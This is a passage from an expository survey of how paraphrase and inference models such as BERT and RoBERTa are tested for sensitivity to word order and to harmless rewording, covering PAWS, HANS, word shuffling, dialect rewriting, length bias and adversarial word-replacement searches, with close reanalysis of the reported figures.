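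Annotators then read each new sentence without seeing its source, and accepted it, corrected it or rejected it. They kept 14,325 of the 16,280 Quora sentences and 47,290 of the 50,000 from Wikipedia. Five raters judged whether each remaining sentence meant the same as its source. By majority vote, 67% of the Quora pairs and 88% of the Wikipedia pairs were non-paraphrases. Zhang and colleagues kept only the pairs on which at least four raters agreed. One excluded pair was the question of why 20th-century music is so different from 21st-century music, and the same question with the centuries swapped. Three raters thought the questions differed in meaning and two did not.

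Swapping produces too few paraphrases, so for Wikipedia the researchers added back-translation. They took the five best German translations of each sentence and translated each back into English in five ways, giving up to 25 new versions. They chose German because it led to more reordering than other languages. They then removed versions whose word overlap with the original was below 0.9 and selected for reordering. Raters accepted 95% of the 26,897 remaining pairs as paraphrases. The researchers did not back-translate the Quora questions, which the translation systems handled poorly.

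### Measuring the change in order

Zhang and colleagues measure reordering with the word-order inversion rate. They link each word in one sentence to its copy in the other, then count the pairs of links that cross. Two links cross when their words come in opposite orders in the two sentences.

"Flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York" have six links, which make 6 × 5 / 2 = 15 pairs. "New" and "York" both come before "to" and "Florida" in the first phrase and after them in the second, which gives four crossings. "To" and "Florida" also swap order, which gives a fifth. The inversion rate is 5/15, or about 0.33.

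Two sentences can have a high crossing rate and still mean the same thing. PAWS includes the paraphrases "The team also toured in Australia in 1953" and "In 1953, the team also toured in Australia". Their eight links form 28 pairs, of which 11 cross. The rate is therefore 0.39, higher than for the two opposite journeys.

The selection required at least half of the back-translated pairs to have a rate above 0.02. This is a low threshold, because Wikipedia sentences in PAWS average about 21 words, and at that length five crossings out of a possible 210 are enough. The other half may hardly change the order. Some of these pairs differ mainly in one word, such as "formed" and "founded", so they test knowledge of synonyms more than word order.

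### Combining labelled pairs

In the last stage, the researchers derived new pairs from the ones they had already labelled. Suppose s₂ is a swapped version of s₁, and s₁′ is a back-translation of s₁. The label of the new pair (s₂, s₁′) follows from the other two:

| s₁ and s₂ | s₁ and s₁′ | s₂ and s₁′ |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | Same meaning | Same meaning |
| Different | Same meaning | Different |
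| Same meaning | Different | Different |
| Different | Different | Unknown, so left out |

For example, "flights from New York to Florida" differs in meaning from "flights from Florida to New York" but means the same as "flights to Florida from New York", so the last two phrases must differ in meaning from each other. If neither had matched the original, they might still have matched each other, so the researchers discarded such cases.

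The rules are sound if paraphrase strictly means that two sentences entail each other, since two sentences that are both paraphrases of a third are then paraphrases of each other. They are less reliable when raters accept sentences that mean almost the same, because two small differences can add up to a large one. The derived pairs are also useful because, without them, most pairs with exactly the same words would be non-paraphrases and most pairs with slightly different words would be paraphrases, which would give models a new shortcut.

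The final Quora part has 12,665 pairs, 31% of them paraphrases, and the Wikipedia part has 65,401 pairs, 44% of them paraphrases. Another 30,397 swapped Wikipedia pairs had no back-translated partner and are used as extra training data.

### Models trained only on QQP

Zhang and colleagues trained six models on QQP and tested them on ordinary QQP pairs and on 677 pairs from the Quora part of PAWS:

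| Model | Ordinary QQP | PAWS, Quora part |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 83.2% | 29.0% |
| BiLSTM | 86.3% | 34.8% |
| ESIM | 85.3% | 38.9% |
| Decomposable attention | 87.8% | 33.3% |
| DIIN | 89.2% | 32.8% |
| BERT | 90.5% | 33.5% |

All six models did badly on PAWS, and better accuracy on QQP brought no clear benefit. The two best models on QQP, BERT and DIIN, scored below ESIM and BiLSTM. With 677 pairs, each PAWS score has a margin of error of about 3.5 points, so the differences among BERT, DIIN and decomposable attention are too small to be meaningful. A program that answered "same" every time would score about 31%, close to most of these results.

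A badly placed cut-off could have caused such low accuracy even if a model ranked true paraphrases above the other pairs. Zhang and colleagues therefore also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which covers every possible cut-off. Sorting the pairs at random would give about 31%. The six models got between 26.3% and 37.9%, with BERT at 35.1%. A different cut-off would have improved accuracy, if only because most of the pairs are non-paraphrases, but the models' scores were almost useless for telling the two kinds of pair apart.

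One pair that BERT got wrong after training on QQP comes from an older study of how word meanings combine. One sentence says that an office worker with a serious drinking problem hit the bottle, and the other says that an office manager hit a sales worker with a bottle. BERT labelled them paraphrases.

### Which designs can learn from word order

The QQP results could mean that a model cannot use word order or only that its training never required it. Training on PAWS itself distinguishes between these possibilities. Zhang and colleagues trained each model on 49,401 labelled Wikipedia pairs and tested it on 8,000 others. In a second experiment, they first trained the models on 656,000 unchecked pairs, treating every swap as a non-paraphrase and every back-translation as a paraphrase.

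| Model | Uses wider context within a sentence | Compares words across sentences | Labelled pairs only | With unchecked pairs first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | No | No | 55.8% | 55.6% |
| Decomposable attention | No | Yes | 57.1% | 55.8% |
| ESIM | Yes | No | 67.2% | 81.9% |
| BiLSTM | Yes | No | 71.1% | 80.8% |
| Decomposable attention with BiLSTM | Yes | Yes | 68.6% | 88.8% |
| DIIN | Yes | Yes | 88.6% | 91.8% |
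| BERT | Yes | Yes | 90.4% | 91.9% |

The bag-of-words model scored 55.8%, about what a program would get by always answering "different". This version counts pairs of neighbouring words as well as single words, so it has a little information about order. But a swap that changes the meaning and a move that preserves it both break up a few of these pairs. The pair "good person" appears whether the rest of the question is about becoming bad or becoming famous, and the counts do not record how the parts fit together.

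Decomposable attention was one of the first designs for this task to match words across two sentences. For each word, it finds the most relevant words in the other sentence, compares them, and adds up the results. None of these steps uses word order. If two sentences contain the same words, the model matches each word with its copy, and the sum is the same in any order. No matter how much it is trained, the model must therefore give "flights from New York to Florida" the same score when paired with an exact copy as when paired with "flights from Florida to New York".

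To check this explanation, the researchers replaced the model's word vectors with the output of a BiLSTM, a network that reads a sentence in both directions and represents each word based on the words around it. "Florida" therefore has a different representation after "from" than after "to". Accuracy rose from 57.1% to 68.6%, and to 88.8% with the unchecked pairs.

The plain BiLSTM and this version of ESIM use context but encode each sentence separately, so they cannot compare the two word by word. BERT can compare words across the sentences and adds position information to every token, so it can match "Florida" in one sentence with "Florida" in the other while keeping track of each one's role.

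Model size matters much less than design here. DIIN, which detects patterns in a grid of word-by-word comparisons, came within two points of BERT with about 590,000 parameters, compared with BERT's more than 100 million. The two models also make different mistakes. Of the 687 Wikipedia pairs that BERT got wrong, DIIN got 280 right.

When Zhang and colleagues added about 12,000 Quora pairs from PAWS to the training data, BERT reached 85.0% on the Quora part of PAWS, while the bag-of-words model's score rose by only one point. BERT's poor result after training on QQP alone was therefore not due to its design.

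### PAWS in other languages

English relies on word order more than many languages do, so the same failure might not occur in other languages. For *PAWS-X*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) had professional translators put about 4,000 Wikipedia pairs into each of six languages, half for development and half for testing. They kept the English labels and machine-translated the training data.

| Model | English | French | Spanish | German | Chinese | Japanese | Korean |
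|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 55.8% | 51.7% | 47.9% | 50.2% | 54.5% | 55.1% | 56.7% |
| ESIM | 67.2% | 66.2% | 66.0% | 63.7% | 60.3% | 59.6% | 54.2% |
| BERT, trained on English pairs | 93.5% | 85.2% | 86.0% | 82.2% | 75.8% | 70.5% | 71.7% |
| BERT, trained on all seven languages | 93.8% | 90.8% | 90.7% | 89.2% | 85.4% | 83.1% | 83.9% |

The BERT model here is multilingual and was pretrained on 104 languages. After training on PAWS in English alone, it did far better than the bag-of-words model in every other language. Much of what it learned about word order therefore transferred. It did worst in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Yang and colleagues suggest this is because machine translation was weaker for these languages and because their grammar differs more from English grammar.

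The translators saw each sentence on its own, so they sometimes wrote the same name in two forms, such as "Slovak" and "Slowake" in one German pair. A model can then reject a true paraphrase because it fails to match the names, an error unrelated to word order. Still, the best model got 61.7% of the test pairs right in all seven languages and only 1.6% wrong in all of them.

Martynov, Krotova and colleagues (2022), in *RuPAWS*, used machine translation to make a Russian version of PAWS. Since translation can change whether two sentences match, native speakers relabelled every pair, and the researchers kept the 8,814 pairs on which both annotators fully agreed. A Russian BERT model trained on pairs of news headlines scored 85.0% on ordinary headlines and 39.1% on RuPAWS, a gap much like the one in English. The bag-of-words model scored 62.5% and 35.0% on the same two sets. With RuPAWS pairs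 in its training data, the BERT model reached 79.0%.

That last model got 83% of swapped names and 72% of swapped adjectives right, but less than 65% of the remaining types. Swapped names made up three quarters of the non-paraphrases in the test set, so the overall score mostly reflects the type it classified most accurately. Martynov and colleagues examined the paraphrases that the model had wrongly rejected and found that 52% contained names translated in two different ways.

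RuPAWS tests more than word order. Russian endings show the role of a noun or adjective, so swapping words often changes their endings. In the question about good and bad people, "good" is *khoroshemu* when it describes the person at the start and *khoroshim* when it describes what the person becomes. A model could detect the different endings without using word order.

### Sentence templates from HANS

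PAWS edits real sentences, so its pairs vary in many ways at once. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, instead filled fixed templates with interchangeable nouns and verbs, which shows exactly which structure a model gets wrong. Their test, HANS, is for NLI and targets three rules that a model might pick up from its training data:

| Rule | What the model assumes | Case where the rule fails |
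|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | A premise entails any sentence made from its words | The doctors visited the lawyer. / The lawyer visited the doctors. |
| Subsequence | A premise entails any unbroken string of its words | The senator near the lawyer danced. / The lawyer danced. |
| Constituent | A premise entails any complete phrase or clause within it | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. / The actor slept. |

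For each rule, five templates produce pairs where the rule gives the right answer and five produce pairs where it gives the wrong one. HANS has 1,000 pairs per template, or 30,000 in total. McCoy and colleagues chose nouns that could plausibly be the subject or object of every verb, so a model could not reject a pair just because the second sentence was odd.

They tested BERT and three other models after training on MNLI. All four were nearly always right when the rules gave the right answer, but they scored below 10% in most of the other categories, where guessing would give 50%. BERT scored 39% when two people did something together, as in the pair "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor". It scored 0% when the only change was swapping the subject and object.

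People's errors followed a different pattern. Crowd workers were right 76% of the time, and their accuracy was almost the same whether or not the second sentence followed from the first. Three linguists averaged 97%.

MNLI contains few examples that would teach a model to do better. McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 training pairs that fit the lexical overlap rule and 261 that contradict it. In 133 of the 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, so a model can keep the rule and treat negation as an exception. An earlier study had found that the same version of BERT was good at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues conclude that BERT had probably learned this distinction, but that training on MNLI did not teach it how the distinction affects entailment. This agrees with the PAWS results, where BERT failed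 after training on QQP and succeeded after training on reordered pairs.

TextFlint's Overlap generator uses these templates to test paraphrase models. Gui and colleagues illustrate the method with "The judges heard the actors resigned" and "The judges heard the actors". TextFlint's source code shows that the generator doesn't use its input pair. It fills each template in a list and labels the resulting pair "same meaning" if the first sentence entails the second and "different" otherwise. The Overlap sets for QQP and MRPC therefore contain the same kinds of sentence about lawyers and actors, and a model's drop in accuracy on them partly reflects the change from Quora questions or news to these template sentences.

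Many of the "same meaning" labels are also wrong by the strict standard, because entailment in one direction is not paraphrase. "Angry tourists helped the lawyer" entails "Tourists helped the lawyer", but not the reverse. McCoy and colleagues list six examples of entailment when they describe their test sentences. Only one, which turns a passive sentence into an active one, is a strict paraphrase. A paraphrase model that correctly rejects the other five would be marked wrong. The "different" labels do not have this problem, since one failed entailment is enough to rule out a paraphrase.

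### Shuffling the words at random

A simpler test of word order is to shuffle all the words in a sentence. This needs no raters or templates, but the result is usually ungrammatical. *Out of Order* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2020) turned "How can smoking marijuana give you lung cancer?" into "marijuana can cancer How you smoking give lung?" A reader can guess what this is about but can't say with confidence whether it duplicates another question.

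Pham and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT on several tasks, including QQP and MRPC. They selected pairs that a model had answered correctly, balanced the two labels, and shuffled one sentence of each pair. They reasoned that a model with a real understanding of language would answer "not duplicate" for the shuffled pairs. Instead, 83.2% of the answers on QQP and 83.9% on MRPC stayed the same. Average confidence on QQP fell only from 98% to 96%.

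The 83.2% makes the models look less sensitive than they were. Half of the original answers were already "not duplicate", so a model that rejected every shuffled question would still keep 50% of its answers. If all the "not duplicate" answers stayed the same, then 66.4% of the "duplicate" answers did too, and the models changed their minds about one in three. Pham and colleagues correct for this with a sensitivity score,

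(100 − p) / (100 − 50),

where p is the percentage of answers that stay the same. It is 0 if shuffling changes nothing and 1 if accuracy falls to chance. The score for QQP is 0.34.

They also swapped two nouns at random, which keeps the sentence grammatical and so is closer to PAWS. On QQP, 86.9% of answers stayed the same. By the same calculation, the models still answered "duplicate" for at least 74% of the original duplicates. Nobody checked whether the swaps changed the meaning. Most should have, but some may not have.

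The same types of model detected shuffling when their task required it. After fine-tuning on CoLA, a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, only 50.7% of their answers stayed the same after shuffling, because the models labeled almost every shuffled sentence ungrammatical.

Pham and colleagues also found a mechanism that could produce the word-overlap rule. RoBERTa has 144 attention heads, components that each compute how strongly every token draws on every other. In a large share of cases, a few heads in the early layers linked matching words in the two sentences, regardless of their position. Three of these heads did 76% of this matching on QQP. The researchers also tested whether the matching affects answers on a related task, deciding whether a passage answers a question. Switching off 15 such heads cut accuracy on previously correct examples from 100% to 75.5%, compared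 with 97.0% when they switched off 15 random heads.

Another of their experiments shows that QQP depends little on word order. They trained RoBERTa to tell real sentences from ones with two words swapped, then fine-tuned it on QQP. Its sensitivity score rose from 0.25 to 0.46, but its average accuracy on QQP rose by only 0.07 points, to 91.19%. A developer who looked only at the ordinary test score would have little reason to prefer the more sensitive model.

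### Shuffled premises and hypotheses

Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021), in *UnNatural Language Inference*, ran a similar test on NLI but shuffled both sentences, leaving no word in its original place. They made 100 shuffled versions of each pair. For 98.7% of MNLI pairs, RoBERTa gave at least one version the correct label, although its accuracy on the original pairs was only 90.6%.

That figure is less surprising than it looks, because a model guessing at random among three labels would almost certainly be right at least once in 100 attempts, since its chance of missing every time is (2/3)¹⁰⁰. A more useful measure is the average share of shuffled versions that receive the correct label. RoBERTa averaged 70.7% on pairs it had originally answered correctly. A pure bag-of-words model would score 100% on such pairs, because shuffling would never change its answer, and random guessing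 would give about 33%. InferSent, an older model, scored 84.2%, so it behaved more like a bag-of-words model than RoBERTa did.

Two NLI experts who labelled 200 shuffled pairs got 58.1% and 37.8% right. Sinha and colleagues contrast this with RoBERTa, but they had picked only shuffled pairs that RoBERTa labelled correctly, so its score had to be 100%. The experiment shows that people find the task hard, but doesn't give a fair estimate of how much better the model is.

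RoBERTa may have partly worked out the original sentences, since it was more likely to keep the correct label when words had the kinds of neighbours they usually have, such as a noun next to an adjective. If a model can infer that boats lie near restaurants and not the other way round, it can answer correctly without the original order, so keeping its answer doesn't show that it ignores order in normal text. Swapped pairs are more informative. Only word order shows the direction of travel in "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York", so a model that gives both phrases the same meaning has failed to use it.

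Training can make models reject shuffled text. *Towards preserving word order importance through Forced Invalidation* (2023) trained models to give permuted sentences an extra label, "invalid", after which the models stopped giving the original answer in most cases. Sinha and colleagues trained RoBERTa to make low-confidence predictions on shuffled pairs, with no loss of accuracy on normal ones. But neither result shows that a model would pass PAWS, because both sentences about flights are valid and the model has to recognize that they describe different journeys.

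Without fine-tuning, the same family of models depends more on word order. *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity* (2026) notes that scrambling a sentence makes these models worse at filling in a missing word. In an earlier experiment that Pham and colleagues cite, shuffling the surrounding words cut BERT's accuracy on this task by a factor of about 1.3 to 2. Predicting a particular word requires knowing which words are next to the gap, whereas QQP labels rarely depend on such details.

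Recent reasoning models can also do some tasks without word order. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) tests whether they can extract answers to problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, from written reasoning whose words have been shuffled. Accuracy stayed between 62% and 90%, compared with less than 3% when random words replaced the originals. Extracting an answer is easy without word order, since the relevant numbers are probably still in the text. Recovering the order itself is harder. In *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026), large language models had to restore scrambled fixed expressions, each with one conventional order. They frequently explained the meaning correctly but put the parts back in the wrong order.

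## Informal rewriting and other edits that should not change the answer

A model that labels every pair "different" passes every antonym and number test, but a website using it would never merge duplicate questions. Edits that should not change the label expose this fault, because two duplicates are still duplicates after one of them is reworded.

Rewriting one question in a pair preserves the label whether or not the questions are duplicates. However, a model that labels pairs as non-duplicates because of unfamiliar wording will get the non-duplicate pairs right for the wrong reason. Accuracy on the duplicate pairs alone is therefore more informative, though several studies publish only overall accuracy.

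### What TextFlint means by Twitter style

Despite its name, TextFlint's TwitterType edit adds a user name or a web link to a sentence and doesn't rewrite it in social-media slang. In the example that Gui and colleagues give, "I love NLP" gains "@Smith" at the front and a link at the end, and every original word stays. TextFlint's documentation describes the edit as shortening a sentence with common abbreviations, but the only settings it lists are "at", "url" and "random". Gui and colleagues reasonably group TwitterType with edits that add irrelevant information. A model's score on it measures how well the model ignores a user name or a link and doesn't measure how well it handles slang.

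Wang and colleagues ran TwitterType only on NLI data, so their figures do not apply to QQP. Although the added text has nothing to do with the answer, BERT fell from 90.7% to 83.56% on SNLI and by about 7 points on each half of MNLI. SyntaxBERT, the variant with added grammatical structure, lost about 14 points on MNLI. Wang and colleagues suggest that the extra text breaks up the grammar the model relies on, but this cannot be the whole explanation, because SyntaxBERT lost only 4 points on SNLI, fewer than BERT.

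### Rewriting in slang and dialect

Real informal rewriting replaces the words themselves, and annotators can label this separately from meaning. The *Annotation Guidelines for the Turku Paraphrase Corpus* (2021), which cover a Finnish dataset, tell annotators to keep the paraphrase label and add a style flag when one sentence is in standard language and the other in slang. One flagged pair differs mainly in whether someone assaulted four "police officers" or four "coppers". The flag also covers hedging, which can change the meaning. "The bridge seems unsafe" does not entail "The bridge is unsafe", so such a pair would fail the strict two-way standard.

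The closest thing to a QQP test with thorough rewriting is *VALUE* (Ziems, Chen and colleagues, 2022), which converts most of the GLUE tasks, including QQP, into African American Vernacular English (AAVE). AAVE has its own consistent grammar and is not simply casual English, but the test works the same way, since the form changes and the meaning should not. Rules for 11 grammatical features turn "We are better than before" into "We better than before", and "He doesn't have a camera" into "He don't have no camera". The extra "no" in the second example does not reverse the meaning, so a model that treats each negative word as a reversal would misread the sentence.

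For vocabulary, Ziems and colleagues trained word vectors on tweets and took a seed list *S* of known word pairs, each with one standard form and one AAVE form. The average difference between the two vectors gives a direction,

c = (1/|S|) Σ (xᵢ − yᵢ),

and other word pairs whose difference points the same way are candidates for the dictionary. After removing mismatches by hand, the researchers had 1,988 pairs, such as "with" and "wit" or "probably" and "prolly". The dictionary altered 59% of the 390,690 QQP items, while the double negative affected only 1%. They left out MRPC because it is proprietary.

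Three AAVE speakers judged each of 2,556 converted sentences. The majority accepted 91.4% to 97.9% of the changes, depending on the feature. They judged whether the words and their order made sense, so their acceptance is good evidence that the sentences are grammatical AAVE but only indirect evidence that two questions are still duplicates. Ziems and colleagues found that the dialect features can lower a model's performance. Their successor project, *Multi-VALUE* (2022), has 189 edits covering 50 English dialects, but its experiments are on question answering, translation and semantic parsing, with no paraphrase task.

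A much broader collection comes from Dhole, Gangal and colleagues (2021), in *NL-Augmenter*, who gathered 117 edits from volunteer contributors. The collection includes a "Slangificator", filler words, speech disfluencies and paraphrasing by style transfer. They tested a BERT model fine-tuned on QQP, with about 92% accuracy before the edits, and changed only the first question of each pair:

| Level of the edit | Edits tested | Average change in accuracy, in points |
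|---|---|---|
| Word order | 2 | −1 |
| Vocabulary | 30 | −5 |
| Syntax | 1 | −7 |
| Characters | 2 | −12.5 |
| Word forms | 2 | −21.5 |

The vocabulary edits changed only 61% of the questions on average, so accuracy on the changed questions probably fell by closer to 8 points. Spelling edits lowered accuracy more. Replacing letters with similar-looking ones, such as "y" with "v", cut it from 92% to 69%. People can still read the edited text, but BERT receives it as unfamiliar fragments.

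These averages don't isolate the effect of slang. Dhole and colleagues include a "style" level in their classification but not in their breakdown of results, and the vocabulary group mixes slang with quite different edits. One of those edits replaces sums of money and is tagged as possibly changing the meaning. If the amount changes in only one of the two questions, a model that notices and answers "different" may be marked wrong even though it is correct.

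Newer tools do change a text's register. Tran (2026) presents *perturber*, a catalogue of 68 edits, including one that uses a language model to rewrite a text in a formal, casual, academic, legal or childlike register. Tran evaluates the tool itself and reports no paraphrase scores. He also notes that two studies may both report results for "typos" while making different edits. TwitterType shows the same problem with the label "Twitter style".

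### Adverbs, irrelevant text and back-translation

Wang and colleagues applied three other label-preserving edits to QQP. One inserts adverbs, another appends irrelevant text, and the last translates a question into another language and back.

| Model | Ordinary QQP | Inserted adverbs | Irrelevant text | Back-translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 89.0% | 86.32% | 85.48% | 83.42% |
| SyntaxBERT | 89.6% | 86.43% | 84.62% | 84.19% |
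| SemBERT | 90.2% | 85.19% | 82.04% | 82.40% |
| UERBERT | 90.5% | 84.72% | 80.88% | 82.71% |

BERT's accuracy gaps are 2.7, 3.5 and 5.6 points for edits that should not change the answer, compared with 40 points for antonym swaps and 32 for changed numbers. So BERT usually keeps its answer after harmless edits, and it scores low on antonym swaps because it often keeps its answer there too, even though the correct answer has changed. A model that rejected anything unfamiliar would have larger gaps on the harmless edits than on antonym swaps and changed numbers.

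Adding irrelevant text reverses the ranking of the four models. UERBERT, which scores highest on the ordinary test, loses the most, at almost 10 points, while BERT, which scores lowest, loses the least.

The overall gaps may understate the harm to duplicates. If the back-translated set has QQP's usual 37% share of duplicates and all of BERT's additional errors fall on them, the 5.6-point overall gap would be about 15 points among duplicates (5.6 / 0.37). The loss could be larger if the edits also turned some wrong answers on non-duplicates into right ones. Tran reports such cancellation on multiple-choice science questions, where swapping easily confused words, such as "their" and "there", left the average accuracy of several language models almost unchanged but changed around fifty answers for each model.

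Inserting an adverb can also make the original label wrong. "How do I legally download films?" is narrower than "How do I download films?", and CheckList treats two questions as different when one has a similar addition, "accredited" before "photographer". If the label stays the same after an adverb narrows the question, the test scores a model's correct answer as an error.

### Length as a cue

Adding words to one sentence changes its length relative to the other, and this difference can serve as a shortcut. Jiang, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *On Length Divergence Bias in Textual Matching Models*, define the relative length divergence of two texts as

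|L₁ − L₂| / min(L₁, L₂),

where L₁ and L₂ are their numbers of words. Quora's two questions about the most populous state have 9 and 10 words, so their divergence is 1/9, or 0.11. Appending an irrelevant sentence of eight words to the longer question gives 18 words against 9, and the divergence jumps to 1.

Jiang and colleagues sorted QQP pairs into four groups by how much the two questions differed in length. In the test data, duplicates made up 41%, 45% and 38% of the first three groups, but only 24% of the group with the largest differences. A model can therefore gain a little accuracy by treating a large difference in length as a sign of different meaning.

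To test whether models do this, the researchers randomly removed test pairs until duplicates made up 37% of every group. BERT's accuracy fell from 83.51% to 82.57%, and three older models lost between 0.6 and 1.5 points. All four models also recognised a smaller share of the duplicates as the difference in length grew.

The drop is small, and length may not explain all of it. Balancing the groups meant discarding about 3,600 non-duplicates with very unequal lengths. These pairs probably also share few words, which would make them easy for any model that uses word overlap, and removing easy pairs lowers accuracy whatever method the model uses. Wording may also explain some of the missed duplicates, since a long and a short version of a question are likely to be worded differently.

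Jiang and colleagues also tried to predict which of six length categories a text belonged to from a model's internal representation of it. Training on QQP raised the accuracy from 58% to 66% for ESIM but lowered it slightly for BERT, from 73% to 71%, so fine-tuning does not seem to have made BERT attend more to length. Even when a representation contains length information, the model may not use it to choose a label.

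Even a weak length bias matters for label-preserving tests because many of them lengthen only one sentence, by inserting adverbs, irrelevant text, user names or links. If the model then switches from "same" to "different", the cause could be the new length, the lower word overlap or confusion about the content. Adding the same text to both questions can instead push a biased model towards "same". The difference in word count stays the same while the shorter question grows, so the divergence falls, and the two questions share more words.

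### The Adversarial Paraphrasing Task

Most of these edits keep much of the original wording. For their Adversarial Paraphrasing Task, Nighojkar and Licato instead paid crowd workers to reword a sentence so that it kept its meaning but had as different a structure as possible. The original and the new sentence had to entail each other, and they warned workers in the instructions that swapping in a synonym would probably not be enough.

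Two programs judged each attempt. A RoBERTa model trained on NLI data checked for entailment in both directions and set *mi* to 1 if it found it and to 0 otherwise. BLEURT, a similarity measure built on BERT, gave the pair a score that usually lies between −2.2 and 1.1, with higher values for more similar sentences. The payment in dollars was

reward = mi / (1 + e^(5 × BLEURT))².

One worker rewrote "So, can we please get out of here?" as "So is it okay if we please go?" The NLI model accepted the pair, so *mi* was 1, and the BLEURT score was −0.064. Since e^(5 × −0.064) is about 0.726, the payment is 1 / (1 + 0.726)², or about $0.34. The maximum payment is $1, and BLEURT scores above 0.5 earn less than a cent.

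Sentences with nearly the same wording could still receive a low BLEURT score. "Treatment successful." and "The treatment was succesful." received −0.871, which pays about $0.97, although the second sentence only adds two words and a spelling mistake. The entailment check also made mistakes. It accepted "Break a leg!" and "Fracture a leg!" as equivalent. In a companion set of machine-written paraphrases, it rejected a pair because one sentence placed Fort Lauderdale in Florida and the other only named the city. Most American readers would consider that fact background knowledge, but the model apparently did not include it.

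Workers could check the payment for a sentence and revise the sentence before submitting, and every version they checked went into the dataset. The dataset has 5,007 pairs from 1,631 starting sentences. The NLI model accepted 3,232 pairs (65%) as paraphrases, and 2,659 (53%) also had a low enough BLEURT score to pass the task. The 1,775 pairs it rejected count as non-paraphrases, so a model can't get every pair right by always giving the same answer.

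Nighojkar and Licato then tested a RoBERTa paraphrase detector trained on pairs of tweets. Its F1 on the new pairs was 0.746, below the 0.784 they list for random prediction. That baseline is actually the score for answering "paraphrase" every time, which gives a recall of 1, a precision of 0.6455, and an F1 of 2 × 0.6455 / 1.6455 = 0.784. Always answering "paraphrase" gets a high F1 when most pairs are positive.

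The Matthews correlation coefficient is a better guide because it is 0 for a detector that always gives the same answer and 1 for perfect predictions. The detector scored 0.222 on the new pairs, somewhat better than chance, but only 0.358 on MRPC's test pairs. Some of the difficulty therefore comes from the rewording, but this detector was already weak on text that did not resemble its training tweets. Further training on pairs from the task raised its scores.

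### Replacing shared words until the model errs

Shi and Huang (2019), in *Robustness to Modification with Shared Words in Paraphrase Identification*, use a program to search for edits that fool a particular model. The edits change what both sentences are about and preserve only the relation between them. For example, the duplicates "What is ultimate purpose of life?" and "What is the purpose of life, if not money?" become questions about the "measure of value". The new questions are as close in meaning as the old ones, but BERT went from 99.4% confidence that they were duplicates to 85.2% confidence that they weren't.

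For non-duplicates, the program takes one question from each of two unrelated pairs and gives them words in common. In one case, it started with "How can I get my Gmail account back?" and "What is the best school management software?" and put "credit" and "score" into both. BERT then labelled them duplicates, although one is still about how to get something back and the other is about which product is best.

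The search works as follows:

1. It lists the positions it may change, leaving out very common words such as "the". In a duplicate pair, these are words that both questions contain. In an unrelated pair, they are any two nouns, two verbs or two adjectives, one from each question.
2. For each pair of positions, it blanks out both words and asks a BERT language model how probable every word in its vocabulary is in each gap. It multiplies the two probabilities and keeps the words with the highest products as candidates. A word with probabilities of 0.02 and 0.02 therefore beats one with 0.2 and 0.001, because it has to fit both questions.
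3. It blanks each pair of positions in turn and keeps those that most reduce the target model's score for the correct answer.
4. It tries the candidate words in those positions and again keeps the most damaging versions.
5. It stops if the model now gives the wrong answer. Otherwise it replaces another pair of words, up to a fixed limit.

Shi and Huang ran this on 1,000 QQP examples for each model, half of them duplicates:

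| Model | Duplicates, before | Duplicates, after | Unrelated pairs, before | Unrelated pairs, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiMPM | 88.0% | 14.4% | 99.4% | 7.8% |
| DIIN | 89.6% | 31.0% | 99.6% | 8.2% |
| BERT | 89.0% | 33.4% | 99.6% | 14.8% |

BERT's overall accuracy fell from 94.3% to 24.1% on QQP and from 97.0% to 23.8% on MRPC. The 94.3% is higher than BERT's 91.0% on the full QQP test set because questions from two unrelated pairs are far easier to tell apart than QQP's own non-duplicates.

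The results for unrelated pairs match what a word-overlap rule would predict. The edits add shared words, and BERT switches its prediction to "duplicate". A few matching nouns can be enough to cause the switch, even though the overlap is usually much lower than in PAWS.

Word overlap cannot explain the results for duplicates, because replacing a shared word with the same new word in both questions normally leaves the overlap unchanged. A bag-of-words rule would therefore give the same answer before and after. BERT's answer must depend on which words the questions share. Shi and Huang see this as BERT failing to generalise from "purpose of life" to "measure of value". Perhaps BERT has learned that questions containing certain familiar phrases tend to be duplicates, but has not learned this for the new phrases.

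BERT may have been right on some of these pairs and the intended label wrong. Shi and Huang gave workers 100 modified QQP pairs that had fooled BERT, and the majority vote of three workers matched the intended label for 79%. Agreement was 70% for duplicates and 88% for unrelated pairs, compared with 86% and 98% before modification. On MRPC, agreement was 88% overall. If the workers were right whenever they disagreed with the label, BERT's score on the modified QQP pairs would rise from 24% to about 39%, still far below its score on the original pairs.

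### Why a search cannot give an ordinary error rate

A score of 24.1% does not mean that BERT gets three quarters of such edits wrong. It means that for about three quarters of the starting pairs, the search found at least one edit that BERT got wrong. The two can be very far apart. If a model errs on a share *e* of all acceptable edits, and a search tries *n* independent ones, the chance of finding an error is

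1 − (1 − e)ⁿ.

If a model has an error rate of 2%, the chance of at least one error in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. The model would appear to have 13% accuracy, although it handles 98% of the edits correctly. Edits to the same sentence are not independent, so a long search is less likely to find an error than the formula suggests. But Shi and Huang's search uses the model's own scores to choose where to look, which makes it far more likely to find one than random attempts are.

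The result therefore depends on how long the search runs and how many candidates it considers. It also depends on the target model, because the search chose edits separately for each model in the table. BERT's higher score suggests it was harder to fool than BiMPM within the same limits, but the two models were tested on different edited pairs. Testing every model on the pairs chosen against BERT would be no fairer, because those pairs would concentrate on BERT's particular weaknesses.

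Selection also affects the comparison with people. The workers saw only pairs that BERT had got wrong, so their 79% accuracy compares with a BERT accuracy that was 0% by design. Nobody measured the workers' accuracy on the full modified set, where BERT scored 24.1%. Sinha and colleagues' shuffling experiment had the same problem in reverse, since their experts saw only pairs that RoBERTa had labelled correctly.

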